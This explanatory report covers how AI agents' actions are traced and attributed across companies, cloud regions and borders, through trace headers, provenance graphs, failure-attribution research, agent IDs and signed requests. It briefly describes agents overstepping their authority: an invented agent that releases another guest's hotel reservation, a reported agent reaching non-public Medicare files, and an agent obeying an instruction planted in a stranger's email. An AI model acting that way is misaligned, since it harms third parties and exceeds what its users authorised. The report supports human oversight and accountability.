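# Tracing the effects of AI agents across services, cloud regions and borders

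## What it means to trace an agent's action to its effect

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, over several steps, with little supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, fill in forms and make bookings. Tracing an agent's action means working out which agent acted, for whom, where the computing took place and where the effects occurred. The core task is attribution, which means linking an observed effect to the running agent, the account, and the person or organisation behind it. These can all be in different countries. The need for tracing is practical. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026.

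### The agent and the parties around it

Current agents have three parts. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text, including instructions to do something. The runtime is ordinary software that passes text to the model and executes the instructions that come back. Tools are outside functions that the runtime can call, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a hotel's booking records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, counts a system as an agent only if it works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome.

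*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, included only products that had write access to a computer, could choose among tools, and could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. Write access matters most for tracing, because an agent that only reads leaves few effects.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to tell running programs apart. Two instances of the same software can serve different users and behave differently. A provider may process model calls from several instances together on one piece of hardware, so finding the machine does not always identify the instance.

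An agent's action involves five parties. The user gives the agent its task. The operator deploys the agent and holds the account with the model provider. The model provider hosts the model and records the calls made to it. A tool provider runs each outside service that the agent calls. The affected party is the person or organisation whose systems, data or interests the action changes. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells an agent that runs on its own model. The agent itself is not a legal entity, as Chan and colleagues point out, so responsibility for its actions has to be traced to a human or a corporation.

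### The hotel-booking example

An invented case, the hotel-booking example, puts these parties in different countries.

1. A user in Toronto opens a travel company's app and asks its agent to move her hotel booking to the following week.
2. The travel company, which is the operator, is in Dublin. Its server there starts an agent instance for the task and gives it the company's key to a booking service. A key is a secret string that a program presents to prove which account it belongs to.
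3. The runtime sends the request, with a list of available tools, to a model provider based in the United States. The provider spreads its load over several data centres, and that minute a machine in Frankfurt runs the model. The output is an instruction to check the new dates.
4. The runtime makes that call to the booking service, whose server is in Singapore. The hotel is full.
5. The runtime passes the reply to the model, again in Frankfurt. The new output selects another tool from the list, one that releases reservations which guests have not yet confirmed.
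6. The runtime calls that tool with the company's key. The server in Singapore releases one reservation and assigns the room to the user.
7. A guest in São Paulo receives a notice that her room is gone.

The user reads a message saying that her booking has moved. She didn't ask for anyone else to lose a room, and she has no reason to suspect that someone did.

### The questions inside "who did it, and where?"

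The guest will want to know who did this and where. This involves answering at least five questions, which have different answers in the hotel-booking example.

- Which step caused the effect? The call in step 6 removed the reservation. But the model output in step 5 selected that call, and the Dublin company had put the tool on the list.
- Which agent instance took the step? The company may have hundreds running at that moment, all with the same software and the same key.
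- Which account and which person stand behind the instance? The user has an account with the travel company, and the travel company has accounts with the model provider and the booking service. The user authorised a change to her own booking and nothing more.
- Where did each step run? The runtime was in Ireland, the model in Germany and the booking software in Singapore, although the model provider is a US company and the user was in Canada.
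- Where did the effect fall? The record changed in Singapore, and the person who lost the room is in Brazil.

The distinction is older than AI agents. Clark and Landau's *Untangling Attribution* (2010) argued that "the attribution problem" in internet attacks was actually several problems. Attribution could mean finding a machine's owner, its physical location, or the individual responsible, and the purpose determines which of these is worth finding. A defender trying to stop a flood of hostile traffic needs the attacking machines' network addresses immediately, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person and can wait.

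The same holds for the lost room. If the guest only wants the room back, identifying step 6 is enough, because the booking service can reverse the change without knowing anything about the agent. To prevent a repeat, the Dublin company needs to identify the instance and the model output from step 5. A regulator needs to know which organisation is responsible and where the steps took place, because the locations affect which country's law applies.

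### What each party can see

The evidence for these answers exists, but different parties hold it.

| Party in the hotel-booking example | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User (Toronto) | Her request and the agent's final reply | The tool calls, the place where the model ran, the guest's loss |
| Operator (Dublin) | The request, the instance's history, the tool calls and their replies | The effect on the guest; the data centre used, unless the model provider discloses it |
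| Model provider (US company, machine in Frankfurt) | The text going into and out of the model, the time, the operator's account | What the calls did outside; the user's name, unless the operator passes it on |
| Tool provider (Singapore) | The calls, the key, the sender's network address, the changed record | The user's instruction, the model and its provider |
| Affected party (São Paulo) | The cancellation | The agent, the instance and every account behind it |

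Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the central difficulty an observability gap. The people or systems affected by an agent can observe its actions but not the account behind them, while the model provider can observe model calls and accounts but not the outside events those calls produced. The provider may well have a log entry for the reservation's release, because the runtime in Dublin reports each tool's reply back to the model. But the provider cannot confirm that the release happened, and without a lead from outside it has no reason to look for that entry among all its customers' traffic. Chocron and colleagues propose supplying the lead with a canary, which is distinctive content placed where the agent will read it so that the provider can later search for it.

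Chained services produced a milder form of this gap long before agents. When A asks B for something and B calls on C to help, B and C may exchange credentials, but C does not learn who A is. Clark and Landau describe the normal remedy, in which C complains to B and B complains to A. In the hotel-booking example, the guest would complain to the booking service, the booking service would complain to the Dublin company, and the Dublin company would look up its user. This works if every party in the chain keeps records and responds to complaints. It also assumes that someone in the middle accepts responsibility for what passes through, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that the layering of model providers, agent builders and deploying businesses tends to leave no single entity with clear responsibility.

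### Why agents make an old problem harder

Human attackers are hard to trace too. They break into one computer to attack a second and use the second to reach a third. Clark and Landau considered these multi-stage attacks the hardest to deter, especially when the machines are in different jurisdictions. Anecdotal evidence already suggested at the time that attackers picked countries where a vigorous investigation was unlikely. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that agents use much the same accounts and networks as people and are not inherently more anonymous. But agents do change the number of cases, the speed at which they arise and the quality of the evidence.

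Speed is the simplest of these. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that agents' processes can run faster than people can monitor them. In the hotel-booking example, the run might take twenty seconds, and the guest is the first person to notice anything.

Tracing is harder when there are many agents. One operator runs many instances at once, and an instance can start sub-agents to handle parts of its task. According to the same guidance, operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the delegation chain, the sequence by which authority passes from a person to an agent and onward. A log entry may then lead to an instance that existed for a few seconds and received its instructions from another instance.

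A credential is weak evidence of which agent acted, because an agent normally uses a key or login that belongs to someone else, and several agents often share one. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. The booking service in Singapore would have the same problem with an honest mistake, because its log would show the Dublin company's key whichever instance had used it.

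Agents also choose their tools while running, so nobody can list in advance which services a task will use. Even the wording of a tool's description can affect the choice, because models select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The chosen tool may operate where the operator has no monitoring. An investigator cannot rely on running the task again to see what happened, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

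Clark and Landau observed that prosecutors build cases more on search warrants and following the money than on technical evidence of online identity. But when an agent causes harm that nobody intended, as in the lost-room case, there may be no money to follow and no suspect with a motive.

Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods of investigation suffice for single incidents, but base their argument on the volume of incidents. They draw an analogy with software security, where submissions to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the US standards institute that adds detail to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. This is good evidence that case-by-case work can fail when there are too many cases, but because the figures count software flaws, they are little help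 in estimating how many agent incidents will need tracing.

Most capable agents send their inputs to a hosted model, and the host can keep a record of them under a customer account. This helps investigators, who have no such log of a human intruder's deliberations. They lose this advantage when operators run a model on their own machines.

### *Visibility into AI Agents* and what followed

Much of the policy discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote when agents still failed at many simple tasks. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and examines three ways to increase it.

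Agent identifiers show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. The identifier could be a short header on a request to an online service or a watermark on an image. It could also point to an "agent card" with further details, such as the agent's permissions, developer and user. In real-time monitoring, software checks the agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what breaks a rule. A rule that an agent may touch only its own user's bookings would have stopped the agent in the hotel-booking example at step 6. Activity logs record inputs and outputs so that events can be reconstructed afterwards. The paper recommended that both the company running the agent and the tool provider keep logs, because the company's logs explain the agent's behaviour and the provider's logs show what the tool did.

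Companies can monitor an agent's activity without storing it, and in 2024 some cloud companies already sold model access without logging to business customers who worried about confidentiality. This arrangement protects customers against some harms as they occur but leaves less to examine later. Some harms surface long after an agent has finished, so logs must be kept after it stops running. If agents take over much of what people do, those logs will also contain information about people. Chan and colleagues suggested collecting more where the risk is higher and releasing identifiable records only to those who show a need for them. They offered these measures as options for study and did not call for their immediate adoption.

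They also saw that some users would run agents on their own hardware, beyond the reach of any such company. For those cases they suggested relying on cloud providers, who can notice very large workloads, and tool providers, who can refuse requests without an identifier. An agent can get around that refusal by using the ordinary website as a person would.

In 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguished the identifier from identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person. Chan and colleagues compared this to the licence plates and registries that connect a car to a driver. They stressed that the identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. Fifteen years earlier, Clark and Landau had considered licence plates for internet traffic and rejected them because a sophisticated attacker works through other people's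 machines, so the plate would lead to a victim. The same objection applies to agents with stolen keys, but it is much weaker for careless operators such as the Dublin company, who have no wish to hide.

Practice has lagged behind the proposals. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven agents published stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The survey relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their developers did not document.

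## Linking an effect to the step that caused it

In the hotel example, the booking service can easily find the call that released the guest's reservation. To learn what led to that call, an investigator has to match the service's record with records in Dublin and at the model provider. Engineers already have a method for this, distributed tracing, which gives each request an identifier that travels with it from service to service. They use it mainly to debug software spread over many machines. It works best inside one company, and it shows the order of the steps but not which one caused the outcome.

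### How distributed tracing works

The basic record is a span, which describes one piece of work, such as a tool call, and records its start time, end time and identifier. A trace is all the spans that one request set off.

1. The first service to handle the request creates a random trace identifier and opens a span for the whole job. This root span has no parent.
2. For each smaller piece of work, the service opens another span and records the root span's identifier as its parent.
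3. When the service calls another service, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that is making the call.
4. The receiving service opens its own span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent.
5. Each service sends its finished spans to a store. Software there groups them by trace identifier and connects each span to its parent, which produces a tree.

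In the hotel-booking example, the main spans might look like this, with each identifier cut to its first four characters.

| Span | Work | Recorded in | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a2b | The whole agent run | Dublin | None |
| 3c4d | First model call (step 3) | Dublin | 1a2b |
| 5e6f | Call to check the dates (step 4) | Dublin | 1a2b |
| 7a8b | Second model call (step 5) | Dublin | 1a2b |
| 00f0 | Call to the release tool (step 6) | Dublin | 1a2b |
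| b9c7 | Release of the reservation (step 6) | Singapore | 00f0 |
| d1e2 | Notice to the guest (step 7) | Singapore | b9c7 |

An investigator can start from the notice and follow the parent spans up through the release and the tool call to a single agent run in Dublin, which the company's shared key could not identify. The spans are split between two companies' stores. The shared identifier makes it possible to match them, but someone with one company's spans still has to ask for the other's.

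### The traceparent header

Services from different vendors need a common format for these identifiers. The usual one is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation from the main standards body for the web. It defines a line called `traceparent` that a program adds to the headers of a web request. The Dublin runtime's call to the release tool could carry this one:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

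| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 4bf92f35… (32 characters) | The identifier of the whole trace |
| parent-id | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The caller's identifier for this request |
| trace-flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded its part of the trace |

The server in Singapore keeps the trace-id. When it calls a mail service to notify the guest, it replaces the parent-id with its own span's identifier, so the new header is `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b9c7c989f97918e1-01`. A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries, where different tracing products record their own position in the trace.

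The header contains no names, and W3C forbids putting personal information in it. Whoever finds the trace-id in Singapore therefore learns nothing about the user or the Dublin company until someone looks it up in Dublin's records. The header also has no signature, so a caller can invent a trace-id or copy one from another request. The standard warns that attackers could forge colliding identifiers to make monitoring data unusable. A matching trace-id is a good lead when both companies are honest, but it proves little against a dishonest one. Even between honest companies, someone could alter the stored spans later, a problem that tamper-evident logs address.

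Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces, because storing every span is expensive and a sample can show engineers how a system usually behaves. An affected party, however, needs the record of one particular run. If the Dublin company keeps one trace in 100, chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that it did not keep the trace of the run that lost the guest's room. Some systems wait until each request ends and keep the traces of those that were slow or returned an error. This would not help the guest either, since the agent finished quickly and every call succeeded.

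### What agent software records and passes on

A generic trace shows that one program called another. Someone investigating an agent's action also needs to know which agent and model were involved. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has drafted common names for this information. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define an `invoke_agent` span for an agent's run and an `execute_tool` span for a tool call. Fields on these spans hold the agent's name, version and identifier, the conversation's identifier, the model requested and the model that produced the response. Another field holds the response's identifier. This may be the most useful field for tracing, because an operator can give the identifier to the model provider and ask for the matching log entry.

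The field for the model provider's name is less reliable. Many companies offer models through the same programming interface, so the name that the monitoring software records is sometimes a guess and, according to the conventions, may be wrong.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that traces include prompts, outputs and the full content of tool calls only if the operator opts in. This default is reasonable because prompts can contain customers' messages and business secrets. But a default trace from Dublin would show that the agent called the release tool and omit the text that led to the choice.

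The conventions are unfinished. They still had "Development" status in May, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Field names have changed, and OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep emitting the old version by default, so two companies can both follow the conventions and still label the same fact differently.

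Trace identifiers also have to pass through the protocols that agents use. Messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, do not always travel as web requests, so a web header is not enough. MCP instead carries `traceparent`, `tracestate` and a companion field called `baggage` in `_meta`, a part of each message reserved for extra information. Some developers already did this, and the convention was written down to stop others from choosing different names, which would break the link. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July lists it among its minor changes.

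Not every tool fully supports the documented convention. The official Ruby package passes the fields through untouched, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, so developers have to connect them to a tracing system themselves. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the official Python package passes trace context on natively, while version 1 needs patches to its internal code. Older installations will probably leave gaps in traces for some time.

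The July specification also made trace identifiers more useful. If the connection breaks while a tool is replying, the agent's software must now resend the call as a new request with a new request number. The booking service might release one reservation before the connection fails and a second after the call is resent. Judging by their request numbers, the two calls would seem unrelated, but a shared trace-id would show that they belonged to the same run.

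The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one company's agent give work to another's. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The project's 2025 guidance for businesses recommended, but did not require, that A2A software pass on the W3C headers. It also described agents as opaque to each other, meaning that they do not share memory or tools. A company that hands a task to another company's agent can therefore trace it only up to the handover.

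*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension that has an agent log each tool and each agent it called. If the second agent also supports the extension, its log can be included in the first agent's log. This lets the caller see the whole job, but the company running the second agent decides whether to offer its log, and the caller has to trust the log it receives.

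The `baggage` field can carry facts about the request as well as identifiers. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes cloud platform, would use it to pass an identifier for the user who delegated authority. The booking service could then identify the user the agent was acting for. But baggage is only a label that the sender writes, unlike the signed tokens that some systems use to carry authority.

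### Where the trace breaks

Companies sometimes break a trace on purpose. W3C allows a service to discard the incoming identifier and start a new trace, which prevents outsiders from linking several requests to the same transaction. It recommends doing this sparingly, in cases such as login requests that cross the company's boundary. If the booking service restarts every trace from outside, its records and Dublin's no longer share an identifier, so an investigator has to match them by time, key and reservation number. This is feasible for one cancellation but much harder for thousands of similar calls in the same minute. The service could avoid the problem by storing the old identifier with the new one.

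Other breaks are accidents. syn-zhu's *fix* (2026), a proposed code change for the agent platform kagent, reports that the platform's controller dropped `traceparent` when it forwarded messages between agents. Queues cause a similar problem. When one agent leaves a task in a queue for another to pick up later, no web request connects the two. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) describes how the second agent then starts its own trace, so one job appears as two. Developers can repair both faults by copying the identifier into the forwarded or queued message.

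Effects are harder to trace when an agent uses a web page. When it clicks a button, the browser sends the same request it would send for a person, normally without a trace header. Adding the header can make the page fail, because browsers block some requests to other sites that carry headers those sites have not approved. If the Dublin company's agent had used the hotel's public website instead of the booking service's tool, the trace would have ended at the click.

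Emails and files usually carry no trace identifier. One agent may write a summary into a shared document, and another may read it a week later and act on it. The second agent's trace will show that it opened the document, but not who wrote the sentence it acted on or what that author had been reading.

Memory creates the same gap inside a single agent. Many agents save notes from one session and read them in later ones. Suppose that a month before the guest lost her room, the travel company's agent had helped another customer and saved the note "when a hotel is full, release unconfirmed reservations". The trace of the later run would contain every span but would not show where the mistake originated. The company could close this gap by storing with each note the trace-id of the session that produced it.

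### Provenance graphs

Provenance graphs include notes, documents and sentences in emails, which don't fit well in a tree of calls because they are things rather than calls. The standard vocabulary comes from another W3C recommendation, Moreau and Missier's *PROV-DM* (2013), which describes the history of a result with three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a message or a database record. An activity happens over a period and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is wider than "AI agent".

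Named relations connect these elements. In the hotel-booking example, part of the graph would read as follows.

- The second model call *used* the user's request, the reply that the hotel was full, and the saved note.
- The model's output *was generated by* that call.
- The release *used* the output and generated a changed reservation record.
- The release *was associated with* the agent instance, which *acted on behalf of* the Dublin company.
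- The saved note *was generated by* an activity in another customer's session a month earlier.

The last line lets the investigator link one session to another. A graph can make this link because an entity created in one trace can be used in many others, whereas a span has a single parent in a single trace.

PROV predates today's agents and has no specific terms for prompts or models. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added them in *PROV-AGENT*, which treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. Their system collects these records while a workflow runs and links them to the workflow's other data. They demonstrated it on a manufacturing workflow that spanned local devices, cloud services and a supercomputer. A user can trace a decision back to the prompt and inputs that led to it, and forward to the results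 that depended on it. The participants in this scientific workflow had agreed to cooperate, so the demonstration doesn't show whether competing companies would share such records.

Provenance should also stay separate from authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from. For example, a user may authorise an agent to read an email inbox, where it finds and obeys an instruction in a stranger's message. An investigator with only the delegation graph would trace the action to the user and could blame the wrong person, because the stranger's role appears only in the provenance graph.

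Provenance graphs include too much. A model call uses everything in its input, which may be hundreds of pages of instructions, earlier replies and notes. The graph correctly connects the output to all of it, including the parts that did not affect it. PROV-DM notes that an activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first.

### From sequence to cause

The span table has a similar limitation. The second model call (7a8b) and the call to the release tool (00f0) are siblings under the same run. The tree shows their order, but not whether the model's output led to the tool call. To establish a cause, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if a step had been different.

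Researchers have tried to automate this task, which they call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task and introduces a benchmark called Who&When, which contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting that one action would have made the task succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

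The researchers then gave the logs to language models and compared three procedures. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, where some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

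Later methods improved on this by explicitly considering whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model infer the hidden reason for an error, propose a minimal correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. Accuracy at identifying the step rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the more complex hand-built system. These figures come from 2025 models and probably understate what current ones can do. A tool with this accuracy can suggest where to look first, but more than half of its answers would be wrong.

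Work in 2026 has put more emphasis on evidence that a person can check. *AgentRx*, by Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), derives rules from the tool descriptions and the operator's policies, then tests each step of a failed run against them. It lists the violations with supporting evidence, and a language model uses this list to pick out the critical step. On 115 failed runs that the researchers had annotated by hand, this method located failures more accurately than existing ones. Given a rule against changing other people's bookings, such a system would flag step 6 and cite the reservation number.

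All of this research starts from a failed task. In the hotel-booking example, the task succeeded, since the user got her new dates. A tool that looks for the cause of a failure can't be applied until someone labels the guest's loss as a failure. The benchmarks also supply complete logs, which an investigator working across several companies will rarely have. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the same tools would trace harm to outsiders.

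### What a replay can show

An investigator can run the agent again with one step changed, rather than predict what would have happened. *DoVer*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), automates this. The system forms a hypothesis about which step went wrong, edits the instruction or plan at that point, and lets the agents continue. On two sets of general assistant tasks, this turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses, leaving 40–70% undecided even though the whole system was available for testing.

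One replay is weak evidence because the same input can produce different outputs. Some model providers accept a seed, a number that, according to OpenTelemetry's description of the field, only makes a repeated result more likely. Running each version many times gives stronger evidence. Suppose the Dublin company replays step 5 twenty times with the release tool on the list, and the agent releases someone's reservation in 14 of the replays. The company then removes the tool and repeats the test, and no reservation is lost. This would be good evidence that offering the tool created the risk, though it would not explain why the model called the tool in the original run.

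The replay also needs the original model version, the original input and a safe copy of the outside services the agent used. Running it against the real booking service could release 14 more reservations, so the company would have to simulate the service from its recorded replies. This works until the changed step leads the agent to make a call it didn't make in the original run. There is no recorded reply to that call, so from then on the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

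Replays can also reveal several causes where people expected one. Ma and colleagues found that different corrections could each repair the same failed run, and concluded that looking for a single step to blame is often misguided. The guest would have kept her room if the Dublin company had not offered the release tool, if the model had selected another tool, or if the booking service had refused to let one customer's agent release another customer's reservation. Replays can confirm all three causes but cannot establish which company should have prevented the loss, because that depends on each company's duties.

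### Effects that no single agent produced

Changing one step to see whether the effect still happens can fail to identify any cause when several agents act at once. Suppose a hotel has ten free rooms, and six agents from six companies each try to hold two while they compare prices. The first five agents take all ten rooms, and a person who wants to book finds the hotel full. If any one agent is removed, the other five still fill the hotel, so by this test none of the six caused the problem. An investigator has to test groups of agents instead. Removing any two leaves two rooms free, which shows that the number of agents mattered but gives no obvious way to divide responsibility among them.

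Tracing has trouble with such cases because each agent's run has its own trace-id, and each of the six traces looks normal. The holds appear together only at the booking service. Who can investigate further depends on who governs the agents, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can pool the traces and replay them together. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, those rules could require them to keep and share compatible traces. On the open internet, no central authority can require this, so an investigator would have to approach the six companies one at a time.

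## Identifiers for AI agents

A trace identifier labels a request but doesn't name the agent that made it, and requests to an ordinary website usually carry no trace identifier. The site's operator then needs another way to find out whose agent visited. An agent identifier is a name, number or key that distinguishes one agent from others and can lead to whoever is responsible for it. Designs differ mainly in what they identify and how hard they are to fake.

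### What an identifier refers to

An identifier can refer to the agent's software, the model version, the running instance, the account, or the legal person (a human or organisation that the law can hold responsible). The differences become clear when an agent starts a sub-agent. Suppose the Dublin company's agent hands the search for a room to a sub-agent, which runs for eight seconds and releases the guest's reservation.

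| What the identifier refers to | In this case | Use to the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The company's booking assistant, version 3 | It can block the product, but cannot tell one run from another |
| Model version | The hosted model behind both agents | It can report a fault, but many unrelated companies use the same model |
| Instance | The sub-agent that ran for eight seconds | It can ask Dublin for the records of that run |
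| Account | The Dublin company's key | It can suspend the company, along with all the company's other users |
| Legal person | The Dublin company or the user in Toronto | It can complain or claim compensation |

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the two are separate instances, and an investigator needs an identifier for each and a link between them. If sub-agents reuse their parent's identifier, a service cannot tell apart those doing different work.

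Standards engineers were still discussing these distinctions at a meeting in San Francisco in late 2026. Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the engineers had not always separated the identity of software from that of one running copy. She also pointed out that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether to allow it. A service can check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

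Identifiers also differ in where they work. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If the sub-agent is labelled "instance 4471" in Dublin, that number can't identify it in Singapore until someone adds whose instance 4471 it is.

### Agent IDs, certification and identity binding

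*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for identifying individual instances of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one chat session. Each ID would contain information about the agent and a unique string that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The paper suggests including the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. A saved session would keep its ID when reopened, but further training of the underlying system would require a new system code.

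In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police get access to the AI companies' logs and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the IDs might only save time, because the police could try to trace the sub-agents' network addresses instead.

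Attackers could change an ID in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. The paper's suggested defences are encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output. None of these helps if the issuing company made a mistake in the ID.

Users can also avoid being linked by pasting the text of an old session into a new one, which breaks the connection between the two, or by lending an ID to somebody else. An AI company may not notice that a user has combined several of its instances into a single agent. A false ID could lead to an innocent user being accused, so Chan and colleagues advised against treating an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive. They recommended limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

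In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues proposed certification alongside IDs and identity binding. In certification, someone vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. An agent instance's ID could carry both its certificates and its link to a legal person.

In the hotel-booking example, a certificate listing the agent's tools could have shown the booking service in advance that the agent was able to release other guests' reservations. The ID would have shown which instance released them, and identity binding would have linked that instance to the Dublin company or to the user.

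Identity binding, certificates and IDs each have limits. Identity binding requires somebody to collect personal information. Chan and colleagues thought it was probably infeasible for individual mouse clicks, so they asked whether binding identities to groups of actions would work better. Certificates can create false confidence, because researchers cannot yet give meaningful guarantees about how an agent will behave, and because certifiers may not do their job. The paper's example is TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices and often skipped the checks. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. IDs are useful only to parties that recognise them, and thieves can steal them.

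### How an agent signs a web request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group, Web Bot Auth, on this problem. Its draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), has bots and agents sign their web messages using an existing method. The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history.

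The method uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to make new ones. If the Dublin company's agent visited the hotel's website, the process would work as follows.

1. The company creates the two keys. It keeps the private key with its agent software and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own web domain.
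2. The agent prepares a request to the hotel's site. Its software signs at least the site's name and the address of the directory, along with the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the directory's address, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and which key to use, and `Signature` contains the signature itself.
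4. The hotel's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature with the public key.
5. If the check succeeds, the server records the directory's address as the agent's identifier. The hotel can then decide whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

The hotel and the travel company do not need to have been in contact before. A company that handles traffic for many websites can also check signatures for them, so individual sites do not have to build their own systems.

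### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, who its user is, whether the agent has permission or whether it will behave well, as Meunier and Major state. They also accept that an operator can abandon one address and set up another, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

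A signature's value as evidence depends on what it covers. The minimum version covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The hotel's log would therefore show that a holder of the company's key had signed a request to the site, but not that the request was to release a particular reservation.

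The company could fix this by also signing the page's path and a digest, a short code computed from the request's content. The draft makes both optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a digest each time would slow agents down. For an agent that changes other people's records, the stronger evidence is probably worth the delay.

A signature does not normally identify the instance either, since all of a company's agents may use the same key. But the draft lets agents sign additional headers, so the Dublin company could add a signed header containing an instance number.

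Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. The company can remove the key from the directory, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the directory, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. During that time, a thief's requests look the same as the company's own. Removing old keys also creates a problem for investigators who need one months later to check a signature. A site that wants to use signatures as evidence should save the public key with its logs.

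Despite these weaknesses, signatures are a considerable improvement on the older methods.

| Method | How a site recognises the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | It reads a line of text in which the visiting software describes itself | Anyone can copy the text |
| IP address list | It compares the sender's network address with a published list | Addresses change, several users can share one, and a cloud company may own an address that its customer lists |
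| Shared secret | It checks a secret string agreed with the operator | The operator needs an arrangement with every site, and either side could have made the request |
| Signed request | It checks the signature with a published key | A stolen key keeps working for a while |

An agent may send a misleading user-agent string even when its operator is not trying to hide. If it controls an ordinary browser, it may send that browser's string so that pages display correctly. This could explain some of the six agents that the AI Agent Index found presenting themselves as Chrome. A signature solves this problem by letting the agent identify itself separately from its browser.

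### How many agents identify themselves

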